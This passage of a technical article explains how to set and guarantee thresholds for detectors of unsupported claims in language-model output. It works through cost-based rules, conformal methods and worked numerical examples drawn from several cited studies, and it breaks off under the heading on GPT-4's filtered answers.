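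At the cut-off, a stated risk of 4.8% corresponds to a real risk of 18%. The operator therefore accepts every claim with a real risk between 4.8% and 18%, as if a miss were only 4.5 times as bad as a false flag. To flag claims with a real risk above 4.8%, the operator would have to lower the cut-off to a stated risk of 0.25%.

Recalibrating the scores fixes this, and so does trying every threshold on labelled claims and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends the second method for classifiers that rank well but give probabilities that are too extreme. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that this method amounts to recalibration. However, the operator has to repeat the search whenever the costs change, whereas calibrated probabilities need only a new cut-off.

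*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure the loss from miscalibration. For each ratio of error costs, it is the difference between the loss at the formula's threshold and the loss at the best available threshold. In the paper's simulated example, recalibration would bring a substantial gain for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6.

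### The usual rules on one set of scores

Most developers pick a threshold by a standard rule instead of starting from the costs of errors, but each rule implies its own costs. The invented scores below show how much the resulting thresholds can differ. A calibrated detector has sorted 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, into five groups.

| Group | *p* | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
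| A | 0.80 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 0.40 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 0.20 | 100 | 20 |
| D | 0.07 | 200 | 14 |
| E | 0.01 | 600 | 6 |

Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues prove in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics* that for a large family of performance measures, the best decision rule is a cut-off on the probability, and only the position of the cut-off differs between measures.

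A fixed threshold of 0.5 maximises accuracy, and is right if a miss and a false flag are equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. A default threshold can seem neutral when it isn't. Valentin and colleagues set theirs at "the 50th percentile to not impose preferences" between the two kinds of error. If they mean a probability of 0.5, the threshold treats the errors as equally bad, but if they mean the median score, it flags half of all outputs regardless of risk.

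**Youden's index** is the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, and the threshold that maximises it also maximises balanced accuracy. If the base rate is *b*, flagging one more claim with risk *p* raises the expected catch rate in proportion to *p*/*b* and the expected false-flag rate in proportion to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*). The index therefore rises when *p* is above *b*, so the best threshold for calibrated scores is the base rate, here 0.10.

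That cut-off implies that a miss is (1 − *b*)/*b* times as costly as a false flag, or nine times in this example. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, objects that this ratio changes with the population even when the decision-maker's values do not. If a better language model cut the base rate from 10% to 2%, the rule would treat a miss as 49 times as costly as a false flag. Smits objects to the index as a default but accepts it for some uses, such as screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor.

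**The largest F1** balances precision against catch rate. With unsupported claims as the class to find,

F1 = 2 × errors caught / (claims flagged + claims unsupported)

Flagging one more claim adds 2*p* to the expected numerator of F1 and 1 to its denominator, so F1 rises if 2*p* exceeds the current F1. The best cut-off is therefore half of the best F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this in general. In the example, the best F1 is 0.60, so the cut-off is 0.30.

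F1 can't exceed 1, so this cut-off can't exceed 0.5. It also depends on the other claims in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the rule flags an item with a probability of 0.1 if every other item has a lower probability. It doesn't flag that item if the others all have a probability of 0.5, because the cut-off is then about 1/3. If the detector gives every claim the same calibrated score, the rule flags all of them, so a very large number of flags may mean that the detector can't distinguish hallucinated claims from supported ones.

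F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. Bouchard and Chauhan choose the threshold with the best F1, but they treat correct answers as the positive class. In the example, treating supported claims as positive moves the threshold from 0.30 to 0.52 and halves the number of flags. Treating correct answers as positive also makes the results look better. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems that the tested model answered correctly about 70% of the time, their best consistency-based score had an F1 of 0.89, but accepting every answer would have scored about 0.82.

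**A minimum precision** protects reviewers from too many false flags. The operator picks the lowest cut-off at which the required share of flags is right. Precision is an average over all flags, so the least certain ones can be right much less often. A minimum of 60% would allow the operator to flag group B, where only 40% of the claims are unsupported. The operator can instead limit the false-flag rate. *HALMES* (2026), a method for intervening when a vision-language model is about to hallucinate, sets such a limit and picks the thresholds with the highest catch rate within it.

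With **a fixed review budget**, the system flags the claims with the highest risk first and stops when the reviewers run out of time. If they have time for 150 reviews, they read groups A and B and half of C. Whether a claim is flagged then depends on which other claims arrived that day.

The next table compares these rules on the same 1,000 claims. The last column gives the total cost if a miss costs 20 and a false flag costs 1.

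| Rule | Groups flagged | Flags | Errors caught | False flags | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.5 | A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1,210 |
| Precision of at least 70% | A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1,210 |
| Largest F1 | A, B | 100 | 60 | 40 | 840 |
| 150 reviews | A, B, half of C | 150 | 70 | 80 | 680 |
| Youden's index | A, B, C | 200 | 80 | 120 | 520 |
| Expected cost | A, B, C, D | 400 | 94 | 306 | 426 |

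The same detector produces between 50 and 400 flags, depending on the threshold. The cost-based threshold has the lowest precision in the table, at 24%, and a developer who judged it by F1 would reject it. It still has the lowest total cost, because missing 54 fewer hallucinations than the fixed threshold of 0.5 outweighs raising 296 more false flags.

The costs also show whether a review budget is too small. After 150 reviews, the next claim has a 20% chance of being unsupported. If a review costs 1 and always catches the error, reviewing that claim would avoid an expected loss of 4, a net saving of 3.

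### Sending uncertain claims to a person

So far, there have been only two actions. Many systems can instead remove a claim automatically, accept it, or pay for a closer look by a person or a stronger verifier. Let *h* be the cost of a closer look, and let *r* now be the cost of removing a supported claim. If the check is always right, the expected costs are:

- accept: *p* × *m*
- check: *h*
- remove: (1 − *p*) × *r*

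Checking has a lower expected cost than accepting when *p* > *h*/*m*, and a lower expected cost than removing when *p* < 1 − *h*/*r*. Claims with *p* between these two cut-offs go to the checker. This range exists only when *h* < *rm*/(*r* + *m*), so a check that costs more is never worthwhile.

Suppose a miss costs 20, a wrong removal 4 and a check 1. The cut-offs are then 0.05 and 0.75, so in the example the system removes group A, sends B, C and D to a person and accepts E. The total cost is 510, made up of 40 for wrong removals, 350 for checks and 120 for misses. Without the option of a check, the best cut-off would be 4/24, or about 0.17, and the total cost would be 880.

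A real checker makes mistakes. If it catches a share *c* of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects a share *f* of supported ones, the lower cut-off becomes

(*h* + *rf*) / (*mc* + *rf*)

and the upper one becomes

(*r*(1 − *f*) − *h*) / (*r*(1 − *f*) + *m*(1 − *c*))

With *c* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1 and the same costs, the range for checking shrinks from 0.05–0.75 to about 0.08–0.46. Both formulas assume that the checker is equally reliable at every value of *p*. A second verifier that tends to err on the same claims as the first would be least reliable at middle values of *p*, where the system uses it most.

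The idea of accepting a cost to avoid an uncertain decision goes back to the statistician C. K. Chow, who described it as a reject option in 1957 and 1970. Some designs include this option without assigning it a cost. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which concerns cybersecurity alerts, uses *r*/(*r* + *m*) as its threshold and also escalates very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below it. This is cautious, but without a cost for the analyst's time, there is no way to decide how far below the threshold escalation should stop.

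### HALT-RAG

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) combines several of these techniques in one hallucination detector. It splits the source and the output into windows of 320 tokens and runs two entailment models on pairs of windows. A small classifier combines the models' highest and average scores with simple features such as length and word overlap. HALT-RAG then converts the classifier's output into a probability, using Platt scaling for question answering and isotonic regression for the other tasks.

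The system uses the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a precision of at least 70%. It can also abstain on roughly the 10% of cases in which it is least confident. Goswami and Kurra tested it on HaluEval, a benchmark of summaries, answers and dialogue replies, about half of which are hallucinated.

| Task | Cut-off | Precision | Catch rate | F1 | Precision with abstention | F1 with abstention |
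|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.377 | 71.2% | 85.1% | 0.776 | 79.8% | 0.782 |
| Question answering | 0.395 | 98.4% | 97.4% | 0.979 | 99.8% | 0.980 |
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 70.6% | 77.6% | 0.739 | 78.3% | 0.724 |

For summaries, the cut-off is close to half the F1 (0.388), as the theory predicts for calibrated scores. For dialogue, it is above half the F1 (0.370), and precision is only just over 70%, so the precision limit probably raised the cut-off.

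Abstention raised precision on all three tasks, but it also lowered the catch rate. The precision and F1 with abstention imply that the catch rate fell from 85% to about 77% for summaries and from 78% to about 67% for dialogue, probably because many of the withheld cases were weak flags, some of which were real errors. If a person reads the withheld cases, those errors can still be found. If the system lets them through, abstention makes the flags more precise but misses more errors.

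The expected calibration errors were very low, between 0.005 and 0.013. These figures probably understate the error a little, because Goswami and Kurra appear to have fitted the calibration and chosen the thresholds on the same predictions they used to measure the results. However, the classifiers that made those predictions had not been trained on the examples they were predicting.

The 70% precision is a bigger problem for anyone copying the thresholds. For summaries, the reported figures imply a false-flag rate of 34%. If only 5% of summaries were hallucinated and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 12%. The cut-off of 0.377 also implies that a miss is only 1.7 times as bad as a false flag, which is hard to defend for medical or legal text. Goswami and Kurra recommend conservative thresholds and human review for sensitive uses.

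### When nobody knows the costs

Setting a threshold this way is hard because operators seldom know what a miss costs. A false citation in a report might go unnoticed or might lose a client, and nobody has the data to put a price on it. Choosing a standard rule doesn't avoid the problem, since each threshold is still optimal only for some ratio of costs. Smits adds that a rough idea of which error is worse will do in place of a precise ratio.

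An operator can test whether a rough estimate of the cost ratio is enough by computing the expected cost over a range of ratios. The table does this for the 1,000 example claims, with the cost of a false flag set to 1. Bold marks the lowest expected cost in each column.

| Groups flagged | Miss costs 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 500 | 2,500 | 15,000 |
| A | **70** | 190 | 310 | 1,510 | 9,010 |
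| A, B | 80 | **160** | 240 | 1,040 | 6,040 |
| A, B, C | 140 | 180 | **220** | 620 | 3,120 |
| A, B, C, D | 312 | 324 | 336 | **456** | 1,206 |
| All | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | **900** |

The best threshold changes when the cost of a miss, measured in false flags, passes (1 − *p*)/*p* for one of the groups, which happens at 0.25, 1.5, 4, 13.3 and 99. An operator who believes that a miss costs between 15 and 90 false flags doesn't need a more precise estimate, because the same threshold is best throughout that range. If the estimated range is 5 to 25, the operator needs to work out whether the cost is above or below 13.3, where the best threshold changes.

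The first and last rows matter too. Millard and colleagues compare a model with treating everybody and treating nobody, and count it as useful only at the cost ratios where it beats both. Above a ratio of 99, this detector doesn't beat both, so the operator should have every claim reviewed.

Clinical researchers usually plot the same information as net benefit. For a cut-off *t* and *n* claims,

net benefit = errors caught / *n* − (false flags / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

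At *t* = 1/21, flagging groups A to D has a net benefit of 0.079, compared with 0.055 for flagging everything. This difference is equivalent to catching about 2.4 more errors per 100 claims with no additional false flags.

If the best threshold changes within the plausible range, Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the loss over only that range. The Brier score averages over every possible cost ratio, including ones that no expert would accept. Millard and colleagues warn, however, that an average over ratios depends on which cost stays fixed. Suppose a miss is between 5 and 25 times as bad as a false flag. If the cost of a false flag stays at 1 and every value in the range is equally likely, flagging groups A to D has a lower average loss than flagging A to C (396 against 420). If the two costs always add up to 1 and the cost of a false flag is spread evenly between 1/26 and 1/6, as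 in Flores and colleagues' method, flagging A to C has the lower average loss (30.3 against 36.8). The operator still has to decide which assumption fits the situation.

Fixing the range of cost ratios before seeing the results also prevents anyone from picking the ratio that makes the system look best. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, fixes seven ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to cut-offs from 0.91 down to 0.10.

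## Setting a threshold that bounds missed or false flags

An operator who can't quantify the harm of a missed error may still be able to set a maximum miss rate α, such as 10% of unsupported claims. Conformal thresholding uses the ranks of labelled examples' scores to convert α into a cut-off. Only the order of the scores matters, so the method works with any attribution score, calibrated or not.

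### Limiting misses

The rule has three steps:

1. Take *n* claims that people have labelled as unsupported, and sort their support scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Set τ to the *k*-th lowest score, and flag every new claim that scores at or below τ.

A new unsupported claim then gets a flag with probability at least 1 − α. To see why, add its score to the *n* calibration scores. If the *n* + 1 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. If its rank is *k* or lower, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores are below it, so τ is above it and the claim gets a flag. If its rank is higher than *k*, at least *k* calibration scores are below it, so τ is below it too and the claim escapes. Therefore

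P(flag | unsupported) = *k* / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only raise this probability, because a score equal to τ also triggers a flag.

With *n* = 99 and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. The threshold is the 90th lowest score, so nine calibration claims score above it. The probability of catching a new unsupported claim is 90/100.

The rule requires *k* to be no larger than *n*, so *n* must be at least 1/α − 1. That is 9 unsupported claims for a tolerance of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer claims, only flagging everything guarantees the tolerance is met. With nine claims and a 10% tolerance, τ is the highest of the nine scores, so one mislabelled claim can determine it.

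### Good and bad calibration sets

The 90% catch rate is an average over calibration sets. An operator usually calibrates only once, so the catch rate at the resulting τ may be higher or lower than 90%.

If the calibration claims are independent and their scores have no ties, the catch rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives this by replacing each score with its percentile among all unsupported claims. These percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the catch rate is the *k*-th lowest of the *n* percentiles, so it follows this Beta distribution. For *n* = 99 it is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03.

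The table shows the spread for a tolerance of 10%. The last column is the number of random claims that people would have to label to find *n* unsupported ones if the base rate is 5%.

| *n* | *k* | Standard deviation | Middle 95% of catch rates | Claims to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.09 | 66% to nearly 100% | 180 |
| 99 | 90 | 0.03 | 83% to 95% | 1,980 |
| 999 | 900 | 0.01 | 88% to 92% | 19,980 |

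With 99 claims, 46% of calibration sets give a catch rate below 90%, and about 6% give one below 85%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. Here those examples would all have to be unsupported claims, and few operators have the resources to label 20,000 claims to find that many.

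An easier remedy is to choose a higher *k*. With 99 claims, setting τ at the 95th lowest score instead of the 90th gives a catch rate of at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets. The average catch rate rises to 95%, but the number of false flags also rises.

### Limiting false flags

A similar rule limits the chance of flagging a supported claim to at most α. The threshold is the *j*-th lowest score among *m* supported claims, where *j* = ⌊(*m* + 1)α⌋, this time rounded down. The detector flags a new claim only if it scores below this threshold. A new supported claim is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *m* + 1, so the chance of flagging it is at most *j*/(*m* + 1), which is no more than α. With 99 supported claims and an α of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Supported claims are usually plentiful, so this limit takes far less labelling than the limit on missed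 hallucinations.

One threshold usually can't meet both limits. τ must be high enough to flag most unsupported claims but low enough to avoid flagging most supported ones. If the two groups' scores overlap too much, no value does both. If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the two curves have the same width, keeping both error rates at 10% requires an AUC of about 0.965. The best verifier in Bouke's test on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.853. Under the same assumption, it would wrongly flag 42% of the supported sentences in order to catch 90% of the unsupported ones. With false flags limited to 10% of supported sentences, it would catch 58% of the unsupported ones.

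An operator can still bound both error rates by setting two thresholds and sending the claims that score between them to a person. The system then automatically removes at most 10% of supported claims and accepts at most 10% of unsupported ones. In the bell-curve example, the person reviews 32% of each group.

Neither limit controls the share of flags that are wrong, because that share also depends on the base rate. The detector in the earlier example has a catch rate of 90% and a false-flag rate of 10%. It meets both limits, yet about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

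### A citation guard with a declared catch rate

Goo and colleagues use the miss rule to set the threshold of their citation checker. They calibrated it on QASA, the set of research-paper questions on which they also tested BM25. Each of the 1,375 answers appears once with its supporting passage and once with another passage from the same paper, which serves as the unsupported example. On repeated random splits of this data, the average catch rates matched the targets of 90%, 94% and 98% to the nearest percent.

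They also compared the conformal rule with an ordinary percentile of the calibration scores. With 25 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, the conformal threshold caught 92% on average and the ordinary one caught 85%. The formula *k*/(*n* + 1) explains both figures. The conformal rule takes the 24th score, which gives 24/26, or 92.3%. The ordinary version apparently took the 22nd, which gives 22/26, or 84.6%. Part of its shortfall therefore comes from rounding 22.5 down, since the 23rd score would have caught 88.5%. With 200 examples, the two methods differed by only half a percentage point.

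Guaranteeing a catch rate requires people to review the flagged citations. The next table shows the share of citations flagged at a 90% target for four open models, each used without a literature pipeline and within each of two pipelines.

| Pipeline | All four models | Gemma-4-26B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| OpenScholar | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
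| PaperQA2 | 6.1% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Each single-model figure comes from 250 citations, so the differences between models are uncertain. For example, the interval around the 9.5% figure runs from 6.5% to 13.8%. For PaperQA2 overall, a reviewer would read about six of every 100 citations.

If the catch rate on these citations were 90%, a flag rate of 6.1% would also mean that at most about 6.8% of them are unsupported. That inference is shaky because the guarantee requires real bad citations to be exchangeable with other passages from the same paper, which are probably easier to reject.

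### When the guarantee flags almost everything

The proof holds for a verifier of any quality. A poor score can still meet the target because the rule raises the threshold until enough unsupported claims fall below it, but most supported claims then fall below it too. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured how severe this loss can be.

Sinha's detector averages three scores. The first is the distance between the answer's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and that of the closest document. The second is based on an entailment model's probability for the least supported sentence, and the third is the share of words that resemble nothing in the documents. High values suggest hallucination. Sinha used hallucinated examples to set each threshold, allowing a miss rate of up to 5%.

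| Data set | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers from several models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval, answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The catch rates are all close to the guaranteed 95%. Sinha's formula rounds up where the proof requires rounding down, but with about 600 examples this adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate. The false-flag rates range from zero to 100%. For Natural Questions, Sinha made the hallucinations by giving each document the answer to a different question, and the score separates these perfectly from the correct answers. The WikiBio figure is the least certain, because only about 19 of the 238 biographies contain no hallucinations. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 supported answers and has an interval from 77% to 94.5%.

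A looser tolerance barely helped on HaluEval. When allowed to miss up to 20% of hallucinated answers, the detector caught 80.6% of them but also wrongly flagged 90.2% of the good answers. It was therefore about twice as likely to accept a hallucinated answer as to accept a good one. Flagging answers at random would have been better, since it would have flagged both groups at the same rate. Sinha attributes the failure to overlap between the two groups, but overlap alone wouldn't make the detector worse than chance.

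Sinha then tried other detectors on HaluEval, again with a 95% target for all but the last.

| Detector | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| BGE embeddings | 94.3% | 100% |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 94.9% | 100% |
| BGE reranker, which reads both texts together | 94.9% | 99% |
| Attention scores in the style of ReDeEP | 98.6% | 100% |
| Entailment models in the style of HALT-RAG | 93.2% | 57% |
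| GPT-4o-mini as a judge, without calibration | 67.0% | 7% |

Sinha concludes from the last row that reasoning about the text can solve the task while similarity measures can't. The judge is clearly better than the embeddings, which Sinha estimates would still wrongly flag about 78% of good answers when catching 67% of hallucinations. But the judge answered only "faithful" or "hallucination", so it had no threshold to adjust, and it missed a third of the hallucinations. The table doesn't show that a judge could catch 95% of them with few false flags.

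The HALT-RAG results also suggest that training matters as much as the type of score. Goswami and Kurra trained their original system on HaluEval, and their reported results imply a false-flag rate of roughly 1.6% on question answering, compared with 57% for Sinha's imitation. However, the two tests may use different parts of HaluEval, and a system trained on a benchmark may learn quirks that don't occur elsewhere.

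### Conformal p-values

To limit the share of flags that are wrong, a program has to consider a whole batch of claims together. It first converts each score *s* into a conformal p-value, using *m* supported calibration claims:

*u* = (1 + number of supported calibration claims scoring *s* or lower) / (*m* + 1)

A small *u* means few supported claims score as low as the new claim. If 4 of 99 supported claims score at or below a new claim, its *u* is 0.05. Flagging every claim with *u* ≤ α limits the false-flag rate to α, as the mirror rule does.

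The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once, sets a cut-off that depends on the batch. It sorts the p-values of the *N* claims from lowest to highest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th p-value is at most *i*α/*N*, and flags the first *i* claims.

Suppose ten claims have p-values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and five higher ones up to 0.9, and α is 0.1. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on. Only the first three p-values are within their limits, so the procedure flags three claims. A fixed cut-off of 0.1 would flag four.

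The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the average fraction of wrong flags per batch at or below α, counting a batch with no flags as zero. The p-values in a batch are not independent because they all use the same calibration claims, so an unlucky calibration set distorts all of them together. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that the p-values are positively dependent in a way that preserves this limit.

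This limit doesn't bound misses, and it needs enough supported calibration claims to produce very small p-values. Flagging 50 claims in a batch of 1,000 at α = 0.1 requires p-values of 0.005 or less, which are possible only with at least 199 calibration claims.

P-values also put different scores on a common scale, so a program can combine them. Simply flagging a claim when any of four scores has *u* ≤ 0.1 would wrongly flag up to 40% of supported claims, or 34% if the scores are independent. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for any dependence between the scores. For *K* scores, it flags an example if, for some *j*, the *j*-th lowest p-value satisfies

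*u*₍ⱼ₎ ≤ (*j* / *K*) × α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)]

The small number ε allows for unlucky calibration sets. With four scores, α = 0.1 and ε close to zero, the method flags an example if its lowest p-value is at most 0.012, its second lowest at most 0.024, its third lowest at most 0.036 or its highest at most 0.048. The method can therefore flag an example for one very suspicious score or for four moderately suspicious ones. With a large enough calibration set, the false-flag rate stays within α for nearly all calibration sets, not only on average.

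Li and colleagues combined four measures of how much 20 sampled answers to the same question disagree. These are uncertainty scores rather than attribution scores. The labels came from word overlap with reference answers. With the false-flag rate limited to 10%, the combination caught 82 to 91% of the hallucination-prone questions in TriviaQA, depending on the language model, while the weakest single score caught 30 to 57%. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the combination caught 57 to 71%, slightly less than the best single score for each model.

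The advantage is that an operator doesn't need to know beforehand which score suits a model. The experiment doesn't test the guarantee, though, because Li and colleagues tuned the cut-off until the false-flag rate was 10% instead of using the formula, and their 1,000 calibration examples were fewer than the theory requires.

### Other kinds of error

The basic miss rule treats each claim as a separate example, but claims from the same answer often resemble each other. An operator may also care about the share of errors missed in each answer. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the rule to any loss that has a known maximum and never increases as the system becomes more cautious.

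For flags, take *n* calibration answers, each with at least one unsupported claim. Let the loss *L*ᵢ(τ) be the share of unsupported claims in answer *i* that score above τ and so escape. An answer with four unsupported claims, one of them missed, has a loss of 0.25. Conformal risk control picks the lowest τ for which

(*L*₁(τ) + … + *L*ₙ(τ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the largest loss a new answer could have, so the threshold keeps the average loss over all *n* + 1 answers at or below α even if the new answer has that loss. Because the answers are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α.

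With 99 answers and α = 0.1, the losses may total at most 9. If every answer has exactly one unsupported claim, each loss is 0 or 1, so at most nine claims may be missed and τ is again the 90th lowest score. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, the loss was the share of an intestinal polyp's pixels that an image model missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% tolerance, the loss averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

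The choice of calibration answers matters as much as the formula. Suppose an operator includes answers with no unsupported claims and gives them zero loss. If these answers make up 80% of the data, a 10% limit on average loss lets the system miss half the errors in the rest. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) avoids this by calibrating its hallucination detector only on hallucinated answers.

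Conformal risk control doesn't suit the share of wrong flags, because that share can rise or fall as τ increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the tolerance. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. For wrong flags, this doesn't work in many answers. If the lowest-scoring claim in an answer is supported, the first flag is wrong, so the share of wrong flags starts at 100% and the adjusted loss stays there for every higher τ. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead gives guarantees for algorithms whose chosen threshold is stable, meaning that adding or removing one example has little effect on the loss.

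*Learn then Test* (2021) also handles losses that rise and fall as the threshold increases. The operator lists candidate thresholds, tests for each one the hypothesis that its true average loss is above α, and approves those for which the test rejects that hypothesis. A correction for multiple tests keeps the chance of wrongly approving any threshold to at most a second tolerance, δ. The operator can then use any approved threshold, usually the one that gives the most useful flags. Unlike conformal risk control, this method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the true average loss of the chosen threshold is at most α.

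That stronger promise takes more data. One common test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of *n* independent losses between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. For a single candidate, it approves the threshold if

average calibration loss ≤ α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

With α = δ = 0.1 and 500 answers, a threshold passes the test only if its average loss in the calibration set is 5.2% or less. With 50 candidates and the simplest correction, which divides δ by 50, the average loss must be 2.1% or less. With 99 answers, no threshold can pass, even one with no observed errors, whereas conformal risk control can work with nine answers. *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies this kind of test to image-reading models, shows how checking many thresholds loosens the limit. It tests each threshold separately at α = δ = 0.1, but the limit that holds for all the passing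 thresholds together is 17%.

### Evidence for and against a claim

A flag based on low support doesn't show whether the sources contradict a claim or merely fail to mention it. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calibrate supporting and refuting evidence separately and return a set of passages for each. Their data include the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627, so the first goes into the support set and the second into the refutation set.

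The support cut-off is calibrated on claims that have at least one supporting passage. For each claim, the method records the highest entailment score among its supporting passages. The conformal rule then sets a cut-off that at least 1 − α of such claims should reach. If a new claim has support in the retrieved passages, its set will include at least one supporting passage with probability at least 1 − α. The refutation side works the same way with contradiction scores. If a claim has evidence on both sides, each set misses all the evidence for its side with probability at most α, so both sets include relevant evidence with probability at least 1 − 2α.

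Jenkins and Cardei calibrated on 2,000 claims from VitaminC, which pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia text, and tested on 2,000 others. With α = 0.1, the support set contained a supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one, and the refutation set contained a refuting passage for 92.9% of the claims that had one. Among claims with both kinds of evidence, 84.3% had a correct passage in each set, above the guaranteed 80%.

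The support sets averaged 3.3 passages. On average, only 44.5% of the passages in a set supported the claim, because a passage needed an entailment probability of just 0.082 to be included. Including every supporting passage, as an auditor might want, raised the average size to 8.3.

A weaker entailment model left the support coverage close to its target, at 87.7%, but doubled the size of the sets. The system also gives a verdict of supported, refuted or undecided, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. With the weaker model, the accuracy of these verdicts fell from 89.8% to 51.6%.

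For hallucination detection, the support side is a form of the mirror rule. A system that flags every claim with an empty support set wrongly flags at most a fraction α of supported claims. The share of unsupported claims it misses has no such bound, because the calibration uses no unsupported claims.

In a small live test, Jenkins and Cardei had a model answer 60 questions, split the answers into 194 claims and kept the thresholds from VitaminC. Another language model labelled the evidence. Only 18 claims had a supporting passage among those retrieved, and the support set contained such a passage for 17 of them. However, the system also declared 54.5% of the 176 claims without support to be supported. Many of the 194 claims were remarks about missing context, unlike anything in VitaminC, so the guarantee didn't formally apply. It would have allowed these errors even if it had applied, because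 limiting them requires a threshold calibrated on unsupported claims.

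## Filtering an answer so that every remaining claim is supported

A detector that catches 90% of unsupported claims can still leave one in an answer, and that one claim can spoil the whole answer for a reader.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the target for the whole answer instead. Their method, conformal factuality, has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
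2. A scoring method gives each claim a score.
3. A program deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold τ.
4. A language model merges the remaining claims into readable text.

The threshold is chosen so that

P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α

The probability applies to whole answers rather than individual claims. At a 90% target, one answer in ten may still contain any number of unsupported claims.

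### The highest unsupported score

Let *V* be the highest score of any unsupported claim in a calibration answer whose claims people have labelled. Filtering deletes every claim with a score at or below the threshold τ, so all the remaining claims are supported exactly when *V* ≤ τ.

Suppose an answer has two supported claims, scored 0.90 and 0.55, and two unsupported claims, scored 0.62 and 0.30. Its *V* is 0.62. A threshold of 0.62 removes both unsupported claims but also removes the supported claim at 0.55. If an answer has no unsupported claims, any threshold is safe and *V* is −∞.

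Each answer now has a single number, so the rank argument for missed claims applies to answers too. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest *V* among *n* calibration answers, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here are invented values for nine answers, in order:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | −∞ | −∞ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

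For an 80% target, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so τ is the eighth-lowest value, 0.62. If a new answer has claims that score 0.91, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.40, the filter keeps the first two. A 90% target raises τ to 0.85 and keeps only the first. A 95% target would need a tenth calibration value, but there are only nine, so the program can guarantee it only by deleting every claim.

The miss rule used only unsupported claims for calibration, but this rule also uses answers that had no errors before filtering, so its target can be too easy to meet. If 85% of unfiltered answers are already fully supported, an 80% target requires no filtering, and every unsupported claim may get through.

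The guarantee also assumes that the merging step adds no claims. Mohri and Hashimoto told GPT-4 to use only the claims it received, but the model may not always follow that instruction. They suggest showing the list of claims beside the merged text so that readers can check it.

### What filtering removed from GPT-4's answers

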